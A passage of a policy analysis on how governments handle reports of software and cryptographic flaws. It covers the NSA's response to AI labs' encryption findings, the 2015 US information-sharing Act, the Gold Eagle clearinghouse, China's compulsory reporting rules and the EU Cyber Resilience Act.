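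The NSA's warning is the best evidence that it put mitigation ahead of exploitation. The warning encouraged people worldwide to abandon encryption that the NSA might have been able to break, and according to VandeHei, it came sooner than even the companies had expected. In the EternalBlue case, the NSA warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool, but it issued this warning before any publicly known theft or attack. CISA, CAISI and Cloudflare also knew something about the findings, and an agency that wanted to exploit them quietly would have preferred fewer people to know. Soghoian, a security researcher who is very critical of the NSA, wrote that it had been the most useful source of technical information.

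But the NSA may not have lost much from the warning. Two companies had found weaknesses separately within months, so the yearly chance r that somebody else would find them was clearly high. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Even an agency that cared only about spying would have expected to lose its advantage soon, and it would still have its archive of recorded traffic.

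The scope of the pause is harder to reconcile with mitigation. Chen reportedly told OpenAI's researchers to avoid subjects including lattice problems, on which the new standards depend. People about to replace their encryption need to know whether the replacement is sound, and companies that stop testing it can't tell them. Fear of theft could still explain the scope, since a stolen attack on the new standards would be even more damaging. But a request made for defensive reasons should have included an exception for that testing, or at least an end date, and no public account mentions either.

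The advice to the public was also vague. A hospital or a small software company could not tell from the December documents which of its systems to fix first. NIST's statement of 3 December didn't help much, because it named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings, according to Soghoian. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an earlier explainer with a picture dated 30 September, said that traditional encryption "protects networks from adversaries today". That was too reassuring if the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. However, the phrase is standard in discussions of quantum computers, and it may still have been true if the attacks were too expensive to carry out.

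The blogger Andy Wang proposed a more serious version of the exploitation theory in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026). He suggests that the NSA had known about a weakness in 256-bit curves for more than a decade and revealed it only because AI could now find it. His main evidence is that the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms left out P-256 but kept P-384. If he is right, the NSA protected the government's secrets while leaving the public exposed.

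A simpler explanation for the 2015 list is that the NSA wanted one standard for both secret and top secret information. The previous list had allowed P-256 for secret information and P-384 for top secret. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" also counts slightly against Wang's theory, although the NSA had briefed his organisation and he might not know, or be free to reveal, what the NSA knew before. Wang's theory is possible, since the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis years before academics published it, but it remains speculation.

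On balance, the public evidence suggests that the NSA has worked to fix the weaknesses since 2 December. There is almost no evidence about how it used the findings before then, and it could have exploited them for some months before helping to fix them. Nobody has produced evidence that it read any traffic this way.

The following records would help to settle the question.

| Record | More likely if the aim was mitigation | More likely if the aim was exploitation |
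|---|---|---|
| Dates of the companies' reports and of the first draft of the warning | Drafting began within days or weeks | Months passed before anyone began drafting |
| List of NSA staff who received the methods | Mainly defensive staff | Signals intelligence staff, with instructions to use them |
| Text of the request to pause | Exception for testing the new standards, and an end date | No exceptions and no end date |
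| The NSA's older research on the affected algorithms | No sign of the weaknesses | A known attack, kept secret |
| Any submission to the VEP | A recommendation to disclose | A recommendation to keep the weaknesses secret, or no submission |

The estimated number of steps the attack requires also matters. If it is closer to 2¹⁰⁰ than to 2⁸⁰, neither the NSA nor anyone else could have used the attack to read traffic, and the exploitation theory fails. A low number would show that exploitation was possible, but not that it happened. The companies probably have their own estimates and could publish a rough figure without revealing the method, although even that would help a hostile state judge whether the method was worth searching for. Most of the other records are probably classified, but the NSA's inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress could ask to see them.

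### What the case says about willingness to report

Both companies reported the weaknesses, although no known law required it and they must have known that the NSA breaks codes. They made their findings separately, so the case provides two examples of a developer choosing to report.

This is still limited evidence. Without dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported "promptly". A company that found a similar weakness and kept quiet would not appear in the public record. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own reasons to report. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and they need good relations with a government that had restricted the sale of Anthropic's models in June.

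Unlike the laboratory in the router example, the companies had no manufacturer to notify, because no single company makes or can repair an encryption algorithm that the whole internet uses. Anthropic shared its lattice research with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. It is unknown whether Anthropic showed the more dangerous findings to any independent experts. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke publicly.

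The aftermath of these reports may discourage future ones. According to Reuters' sources, the pause frustrated researchers, Anthropic lost nearly two months of work, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts argued that controls on research would damage national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

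A researcher who finds the next weakness will know that telling the government could end the project. This would be a problem even if the NSA did no spying, because a purely defensive agency might also restrict dangerous research. But the NSA's spying makes it harder to persuade researchers that the restriction protects everyone. Soghoian wrote that much of the cryptographic community regards the agency as a malicious actor, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead.

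The effect will probably be larger on academic cryptographers than on OpenAI and Anthropic, which deal with the US government constantly and would find it hard to hide a major discovery. A professor in Europe who uses a publicly available model to find a weakness does not need the NSA's goodwill and can publish without telling it first.

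## Voluntary sharing in the United States: the 2015 Act and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed their cryptography work with the government in private. For more routine threats, including software flaws, US law gives companies an official reporting route that starts at a civilian agency. Congress created it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, two years after the Snowden disclosures. Reporting is voluntary, and the Act does not let agencies demand reports as a condition of a contract.

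### Who receives a report under the Act

A company sends the Department of Homeland Security a "cyber threat indicator", a term that covers software flaws as well as smaller things, such as the internet address of a hostile server. Under the Act's text in the U.S. Code, the department's portal must automatically forward each indicator to Homeland Security itself, Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Justice, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

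Homeland Security cannot withhold a report from only the Pentagon. The heads of all the departments must agree to any delay before any department uses the report, and the delay must apply equally to every department. If Homeland Security wanted a week to warn the router's manufacturer before the military saw the flaw, the Pentagon would have to consent, and Homeland Security could not use the report that week either.

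The president can set up a second portal in another department, but not in the Defense Department, "including the National Security Agency". Under this compromise, companies report to a civilian agency and the NSA gets a copy. This may reassure a company that doesn't want to deal with an intelligence agency, but the NSA still has the information, so any protection against exploitation has to come from the Act's rules on use.

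### Whether the permitted uses exclude offensive work

The Act has a purpose limit, which the 2026 order on frontier models lacks. Federal agencies may use what they receive "solely for" these purposes:

- a "cybersecurity purpose"
- identifying a cybersecurity threat, its source or a security vulnerability
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
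- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting crimes that arise from those threats of death, injury or economic harm, as well as fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets

The list does not mention offensive work. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a "cybersecurity purpose" as protecting an information system or the information in it.

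If Homeland Security forwarded the router flaw to the NSA, the NSA could clearly use it to write a warning. Using it to read a foreign ministry's diplomatic messages would protect no system and would not normally fit anything else on the list. Using it to break into the servers of hackers who are attacking American power companies is a harder case, because this would protect one system by attacking another and might also count as "disrupting" a crime. The Act's list therefore appears to rule out using a reported flaw for ordinary spying, but not for offensive operations with a defensive aim.

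A government lawyer could argue that the Act leaves agencies freer than that. Its closing provisions in the U.S. Code state that it does not "affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". They also preserve the defense secretary's power to respond to foreign cyberattacks, which under separate military provisions of the Code includes secret operations. If every lawful NSA operation counted as an authorised intelligence activity, the purpose limit would not restrict the NSA at all. Congress probably did not intend that. The clause on intelligence activities comes under the heading "Protection of sources and methods", which suggests that it protects the agencies' existing work with information from elsewhere. But another clause is ambiguous enough for each side to cite. It does not authorise any use beyond the permitted ones, but it does not "modify any existing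 authority" for such uses either.

The limit also covers only information shared under the Act. If the NSA uses its own AI model to find the same flaw the next day, the Act does not restrict how the agency uses that discovery. The VEP might still apply, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the agency had used the shared report or its own discovery.

The Act requires sanctions for officials who knowingly misuse reports. It also requires the departments' inspectors general to review every two years whether agencies used the information appropriately. They must publish the unclassified parts of the review, but findings about NSA operations would probably go in the classified annex that the Act allows.

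### What companies get in return

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator in accordance with the Act. Companies that report electronically generally have to use the official portal to qualify. A company can share information with the NSA directly, but it may lose this protection. The protection covers only the sharing, so a customer could presumably still sue a manufacturer for selling a router with the flaw it reported.

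Agencies must keep the reports out of public records releases. A company that shares a report keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Regulators cannot use the report to act against the company's lawful activities, but they can use it when writing security rules.

The exemption from public records law protects users too, because a published report could reveal an unpatched flaw. But it prevents journalists from using records requests to find out which flaws the agencies knew about and when.

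### Repeated lapses and short extensions

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it with short extensions, though it lapsed again between some of them, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

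On 8 December, lawmakers introduced a House spending bill that would extend the Act again, until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

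The Act's rules continue to cover information shared while it was in force, so agencies cannot use old reports as they like after a lapse. But if a company shares a flaw during a lapse, the Act neither protects the company from lawsuits nor limits how the government uses the information, unless Congress backdates the renewal. Company lawyers have therefore had to check whether the Act was in force before approving a report.

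### Participation in the portal

CISA runs the portal's automatic service, called Automated Indicator Sharing. In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in an audit that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

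The table shows yearly figures from a follow-up review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column also includes defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
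| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The 2024 audit gave different reasons for the two declines. It attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation did not know it existed. But the yearly figures show that most of the participants who left had done so by 2021, so the pause in promotion cannot be the main cause.

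The audit attributed the fall in indicators largely to one unnamed federal agency, which stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system. The agency had been sharing about 9 million items, and the total fell by about 9 million between 2021 and 2022. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also blamed poor outreach for the fall, but these figures support the audit's explanation.

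The rebound in 2024 also came mainly from a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of how willing companies in general are to share.

Neither review attributed the decline to companies' distrust of the NSA or fear of offensive use. For the follow-up, the inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found the service useful. Companies that had left or never joined might have answered differently, so distrust could still have played a part, but the reviews provide no evidence of this.

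### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Act's portal was built for large numbers of small technical warnings, but AI models are now finding many software flaws that somebody has to check and fix. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, created a clearinghouse for these flaws, which the government launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

The order published by the White House puts the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse and requires it to consult the national cyber director and the directors of the NSA and CISA. The NSA therefore has less formal power over the clearinghouse than over frontier models, where its director makes the key determination. But the order does not limit the NSA to an advisory role or prevent it from seeing the flaws that companies submit. The Pentagon also helps the Treasury and CISA manage Gold Eagle, according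 to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

Gold Eagle looks for software flaws as well as receiving reports of them. A senior official said it would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find them, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Any zero-days it finds this way would be the government's own discoveries, so the main safeguard would be the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) rather than the 2015 Act.

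#### The path from report to patch

Gold Eagle relies on an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE through its CERT Coordination Center, which has connected people who find flaws with software makers since 1988. Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as Gold Eagle's intake system, while K&L Gates described Gold Eagle as a separate platform that sends selected reports to VINCE. In its August guidance, CISA tells people with traditional reports to continue using VINCE, which supports K&L Gates's description.

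On that account, the router flaw would go through these steps:

1. The laboratory submits the flaw to Gold Eagle, probably along with many others that its model has found.
2. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps check which flaws are real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. Gold Eagle sends the selected reports to VINCE, where the coordination centre contacts the manufacturer.
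5. The manufacturer writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps to tell router owners, infrastructure operators and federal agencies about it.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). If a manufacturer ignores a report, the government knows about a flaw that remains unfixed.

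Gold Eagle is designed to receive reports of flaws, while developers can report capabilities under the order's separate framework for frontier models. But a laboratory that submitted 500 serious flaws from a week of testing would also show the government roughly what its model can do. Reporting anonymously, which VINCE sometimes allows, would do little to hide the laboratory's identity, because few companies have a model that capable.

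### Gold Eagle's rules on confidentiality and use

Gold Eagle began accepting reports of flaws before the government had explained how it would protect sensitive data. At the launch, the administration also had not said which agency would run daily operations. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that officials were still building a way to distribute the reports without leaks. As of 29 July, K&L Gates had found no published guidance on confidentiality.

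CISA issued a fact sheet on 14 August. Published accounts of it describe what Gold Eagle does and how it relates to VINCE, but mention no new limits on what agencies may do with a flaw. On 3 September, Wiley Rein's lawyers told companies to look first to the 2015 Act for protection, and then to any contract or government policy that applied to Gold Eagle. They cited no rules on confidentiality or use written specifically for the clearinghouse.

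The Act may not cover Gold Eagle. A senior official said at the launch that the Act made the clearinghouse possible and that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act. But K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that reporting a flaw through a university's system counts as sharing it with the federal government, or that it satisfies the Act's requirement to use the official portal. The president could solve the portal problem by designating Gold Eagle as an additional portal, as long as the Pentagon did not run it. Neither law firm mentions such a designation.

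The lawyers were mainly concerned about lawsuits, public records and regulators, but the same uncertainty affects how the NSA may use a reported flaw. If a submission to Gold Eagle falls outside the Act, the company loses its protection from lawsuits, and the Act does not stop the NSA from using the flaw to spy.

The Software Engineering Institute's legal status gives some further protection, because it is a federally funded research centre and federal rules require such centres to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. However, its sponsor is the Pentagon. K&L Gates noted that these centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors, which could conflict with a company's expectation of confidentiality. That duty may cover only budgets and management, and no public evidence shows that the institute has given unpatched flaws to the NSA or Cyber Command for offensive use.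 A company could ask the institute to promise in writing not to do so.

Companies' stated worries are mostly about legal trouble. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said companies might hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet because the government had given few details about how it would protect them. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, he called for amendments to protect companies that report voluntarily. A clear purpose limit would not address these worries, but Congress can put a purpose limit and legal protection in the same law, as it did in the 2015 Act.

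### The experts' criticisms

Two of Gold Eagle's best-known critics are Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, and Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code. They question whether Gold Eagle can do its defensive job, whether the right department is in charge and whether the country needs it. Few of their criticisms are about offensive use.

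Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. She pointed out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that people still do most of the work of checking and fixing flaws, and cited the low number of patches on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. If Gold Eagle finds and collects flaws faster than people can fix them, it will mainly lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws.

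Moussouris also doubts that the Treasury has the trust it needs. Researchers and software makers have worked with the coordination centre for decades and also know CISA, she said, but the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". The Treasury's role makes more sense for banks, some of which were among the first companies to use Mythos. She objects to the Treasury's lack of experience, not its motives. The Treasury may be a better choice than the Pentagon where offensive use is the concern, because it does not run the country's military hacking operations.

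Stamos objects mainly to duplication. He said the private sector was already "doing a great job" and that Congress had given the public role to CISA, which the Trump administration has since cut back. He would restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Moussouris noted that industry had launched three coordination projects within about a month: Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate searches only among its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to the makers.

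Moussouris was less negative than Stamos. She said a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government ran it well. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard created Athena, thought Gold Eagle could help by telling infrastructure operators which flaws mattered and what to do about them. He did not expect people to report flaws there first, but thought it could be useful for those that needed national coordination.

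#### The risk of keeping unpatched flaws in one place

Moussouris' most serious warning is that thieves could steal many flaws at once. She argued that hackers would have little reason to break into a thousand organisations if they could hit the "bug jackpot" in one place. The EternalBlue leak showed what can happen when a government loses a secret attack tool. Gold Eagle would collect flaws for defence, but a thief could use them for attacks in the same way.

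The size of the collection depends on how fast flaws arrive and how long they stay unpatched:

unpatched flaws held ≈ flaws arriving per month × average months until a patch

If Gold Eagle accepted 1,000 valid flaw reports a month and makers patched the flaws in two months on average, it would hold reports of about 2,000 unpatched flaws at any time. If a shortage of analysts stretched that average to six months, it would hold about 6,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that understaffing would both delay repairs and make a theft of the reports more damaging.

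Gold Eagle's central collection creates an extra copy of the details of unpatched flaws, because software makers must keep their own copies to write patches. This holds even if, as a defender of Gold Eagle could argue, some makers, such as small volunteer projects, may protect their lists less well than the institute does. Gold Eagle could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting attack code once the maker confirms it can reproduce the flaw.

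The government's own hackers, at the NSA or Cyber Command, could also use the collection to learn which serious flaws were still unpatched. They might be able to get it through the Pentagon's role in managing Gold Eagle, without breaking in. Even a flaw that makers patch within two months could be useful for spying in the meantime. Neither Moussouris nor Stamos accused the government of planning this. A log of everyone who opened a report on an unpatched flaw would make such use easier to detect, if an inspector outside the Pentagon could check it.

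## Compulsory reporting of software flaws in China and the European Union

An American company can decide not to report a flaw to Gold Eagle, but China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws to the government since September 2021. The European Union has required manufacturers to report some flaws since September 2026. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU law as a change from voluntary sharing to "hard legal obligations". A company covered by either law must report these flaws even if it distrusts the recipient, so its protection depends on what the recipient is allowed to do with the report.

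### China's 2021 rules

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the rules with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the country's internet regulator. A company that supplies a network product must report any flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the company's other duties, which include checking the flaw, fixing it promptly and telling customers how to protect themselves. Under the 2021 text, a company that refuses to comply could be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, so the fines may have changed, but *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still treats the rules as current.

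The rules also limit what people who find flaws may tell others:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, unless the maker and the ministries agree to early publication.
- They may not publish tools made for attacking the flaw, or exaggerate how dangerous it is.
- During major national events they need police approval to publish anything about a flaw.
- They may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

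Because of the exception for the maker, a Chinese researcher can still warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. But a maker that does business in China then has two days to tell the ministry.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about who has to report. Duan and Xie write that the two-day duty applies to companies that supply the product, and that the rules only encourage everyone else to report. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the duty as also covering flaws in products that a company uses but does not supply.

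According to Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, the Chinese government said it wanted an accurate index of flaws and to stop companies from neglecting repairs. The duties to fix flaws and inform customers fit that aim. Cary and Del Rosso also found that the ministry helps some companies repair their software. They thought that if security companies could see all the reports, the companies could learn to detect an attack before a patch existed, which could give Chinese defenders an advantage over American ones. They could not confirm that the companies have this access.

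### How reports reach the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, membership lists and procurement documents to trace how a report to the industry ministry could reach it:

1. A company files the flaw with the industry ministry's platform.
2. The ministry passes it to the police and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. The 2021 rules require this.
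3. CNCERT/CC runs a database of flaws and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that has been linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

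The documents are good evidence that this route exists, but they do not show that any particular flaw was passed on this way, or whether reports arrive before the maker has released a patch. Cary and Del Rosso could not access the ministry's platform, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. Their argument that organisations with ties to hacking "would be negligent" if they ignored the reports is an inference from those organisations' incentives.

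The fall in published flaws is more worrying. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reasoned that if the ministry had been passing reports to the makers, the makers would have released patches and the database would then have published the flaws. A foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry told them that it received no reports about flaws others had found in its products. However, they saw signs of a turf war between the agencies, and people may have stopped sending flaws to the older database.

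The MSS also collects flaws through a separate database that it runs, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). Cybersecurity companies must submit flaws to be its official partners. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. By adding up the quotas for all 151 partners, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the MSS receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones, assuming every company meets its quota. Because these partnerships are voluntary, an MSS hacker who has a secret flaw may have got it from a partner rather than through the compulsory system.

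The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) told Congress as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Most of the published evidence for this comes from the MSS's own database and predates the 2021 rules.

### Delays and altered dates in the MSS database

*China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a November 2017 report by the security company Recorded Future, compared when the Chinese database and its US counterpart published the same flaws, covering 17,940 flaws over two years. The Chinese database was usually faster, publishing flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the US database. The researchers therefore looked for exceptions, and found 268 flaws that the US database had published within six days but the Chinese database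 had taken more than 28 days to publish.

One of these was a flaw in Microsoft Office that the Chinese database published 57 days late. During the delay, a suspected Chinese group used the flaw against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. The longest delay, 236 days, was for a back door in Android phones that sent users' text messages to servers in China. Recorded Future concluded that the MSS was probably holding back dangerous flaws while it considered whether to use them.

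The statistics are weaker evidence than the individual cases. About 43% of the 268 flaws were rated highly severe, compared with about a third of all flaws, and Recorded Future calculated that this was very unlikely to be chance. But the US database publishes severe flaws faster than others, so a sample of flaws that it published within six days would contain too many severe ones, whatever the MSS was doing. The Chinese database did take three days longer on average to publish severe flaws than milder ones, and the choice of sample cannot explain that.

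Recorded Future also looked at 32 flaws exploited by malware that Chinese groups used. The US database published 31 of them (97%) before the Chinese database did, compared with 11 of 13 flaws (85%) used by tools linked to the NSA. If the Chinese database treated both sets of flaws alike, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in five. The Chinese database also published 30 of the 32 within six days, so in most cases the US database came first because it was unusually quick.

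A few months later the company found better evidence. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reported that somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws so that the delays no longer showed. Dates had also been changed for 72 of 75 late entries that the company first identified in this second study. It had not published the full list of 268, so whoever changed the dates must have used a similar method to search for the delays. The researchers checked some of the other entries and found no changes.

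This is hard to see as routine error correction. Someone wanted to hide the delays, though an agency might also do that because it was embarrassed at being slow. The study shows that the MSS probably kept warnings from Chinese users for its own purposes. Because all of these flaws were already public, the study does not show that the MSS attacked anyone with a flaw known only to the finder and the government.

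### Zero-day attacks since 2021

The best-known claim about the 2021 rules came from Microsoft, which reported in November 2022 that hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year. It said the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of compulsory reporting, according to SecurityWeek. But Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the number of zero-days exploited worldwide fell from 81 in 2021 to 55 in 2022, although its figures cover a slightly different period.

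Microsoft gave five flaws as possible examples, but two of them were found before the rules took effect on 1 September 2021. SolarWinds patched the flaw in its Serv-U software in July, and attackers were already using one of the two flaws in Zoho's products in August. Cimpanu was not convinced by Microsoft's explanation. He pointed out that attackers of all kinds had repeatedly found serious flaws in these products. He added that Chinese agencies had no need to take flaws from other people's reports when they could buy them from contractors who would keep quiet.

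His point about contractors is well supported. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, found that since 2016 China had been turning the East Asian market for zero-days into a supply line for its military and intelligence services. That supply was growing before the 2021 rules and kept growing after them, so it could have produced the same rise in attacks.

Later figures do not show a steady increase. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) attributed 12 zero-days to China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in most of 2025, when it counted 104 worldwide. Numbers this small can vary a lot by chance, and investigators often cannot tell who was behind an attack. Recorded Future suggested that China might be saving its zero-days for a crisis. That is possible, but if an increase in attacks is taken to mean that China is using the reported flaws and a decrease that it is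 stockpiling them, no number of attacks could be evidence against the theory.

Better evidence would come from the histories of individual flaws: when the maker told the ministry, when the first attack took place and when the patch came out. Even then, a few attacks that closely followed reports would prove little. Suppose makers report 2,000 flaws a year, and somebody else independently finds 15% of flaws within a year, the lower rate that Herr, Schneier and Morris found for popular software. The chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw in the 30 days after the report is

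1 − 0.85^(30/365) ≈ 1.3%

so coincidence alone would produce about 27 such cases a year. Two hundred attacks within 30 days of a report would be hard to explain without a leak from the ministry, but 20 would not be. Only the Chinese government has the dates of all the reports.

Chinese hackers have probably learned of some software flaws only because of compulsory reporting, since a route from the reports to the hackers exists and the agencies have strong reasons to use it. The attack figures add little to that argument, and nobody has publicly traced an attack to a compulsory report.

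### Alibaba and Log4j

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing company, found a very serious flaw in Log4j, free software that many companies use to record what their programs do. Chen told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the industry ministry learned of the flaw only on 9 December, the day that details began to spread publicly.

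The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing programme for six months. According to the South China Morning Post, the company replied that its engineer had followed industry norms, that it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was, and that it would improve its compliance.

The legal basis for the penalty is unclear. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*, the newspaper noted that the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's software. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) suggested that the ministry might instead have relied on a clause in Alibaba's contract for the threat-sharing platform.

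The ministry had punished Alibaba for a report that got a dangerous flaw fixed, so other Chinese companies could see that telling only the maker was risky, even if the rules seemed to allow it. Alibaba could have told both Apache and the ministry in November, and presumably would do so now.

The Log4j case is not evidence that China exploits reports. The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements* said that a US government review board "did not find evidence" that China had used advance knowledge of the flaw to break into networks. CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j* went further, saying the board had found no sign that China knew of the flaw in advance. If the ministry learned of the flaw on 9 December, it had almost no time to use it in secret.

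The Atlantic Council found that after the rules took effect, foreign companies received fewer flaw reports from China and more anonymous ones, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats*. Some Chinese researchers may have kept warning foreign companies without giving their names. The rules may not be the only cause of the change. US sanctions had already reduced reports from some Chinese companies, and in 2017 China had stopped its researchers from competing in hacking contests abroad.

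### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products.

In the router example, a manufacturer that sells in China would have two days to tell the industry ministry after hearing from the laboratory. Under the EU law it would not have to report anything, because only the laboratory's testers have used the attack. If criminals started using it, the manufacturer would have to meet three deadlines:

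| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is on sale |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, and any steps that users can take |
| 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available | A final report on the flaw's severity, the remedy and, if known, the attacker |

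For severe incidents the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

Each report goes at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. The national team must then pass it to the teams in other countries where the product is sold. The European Commission explains that the team can delay this "in exceptional circumstances" for cybersecurity reasons. The Commission set more detailed conditions in December 2025. The team might delay, for example, because the manufacturer and the person who found the flaw are still working on a patch. A team that delays must tell ENISA why, and when it expects to share the report.

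In rarer cases, ENISA itself can receive only an outline at first, if the manufacturer states that sharing the details would create an imminent high risk or harm the "essential interests" of the team's country. The Act does not define those interests narrowly enough to rule out an interest in spying, but the manufacturer has to cite them, and ENISA can recommend releasing the full report.

Neither the Chinese rules nor this Act requires developers to report what an AI model can do. The EU regulates the most capable models separately, under its AI Act.

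#### The first weeks of reporting

Reporting began and the platform opened on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Six days earlier, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery found that ENISA had not yet published the platform's web address. Companies would have to fill in each report by hand because their systems could not connect to the platform, and ENISA advised them to wait if it was down. ENISA also warned that the platform's clock might show a report as overdue before the 72 hours had passed.

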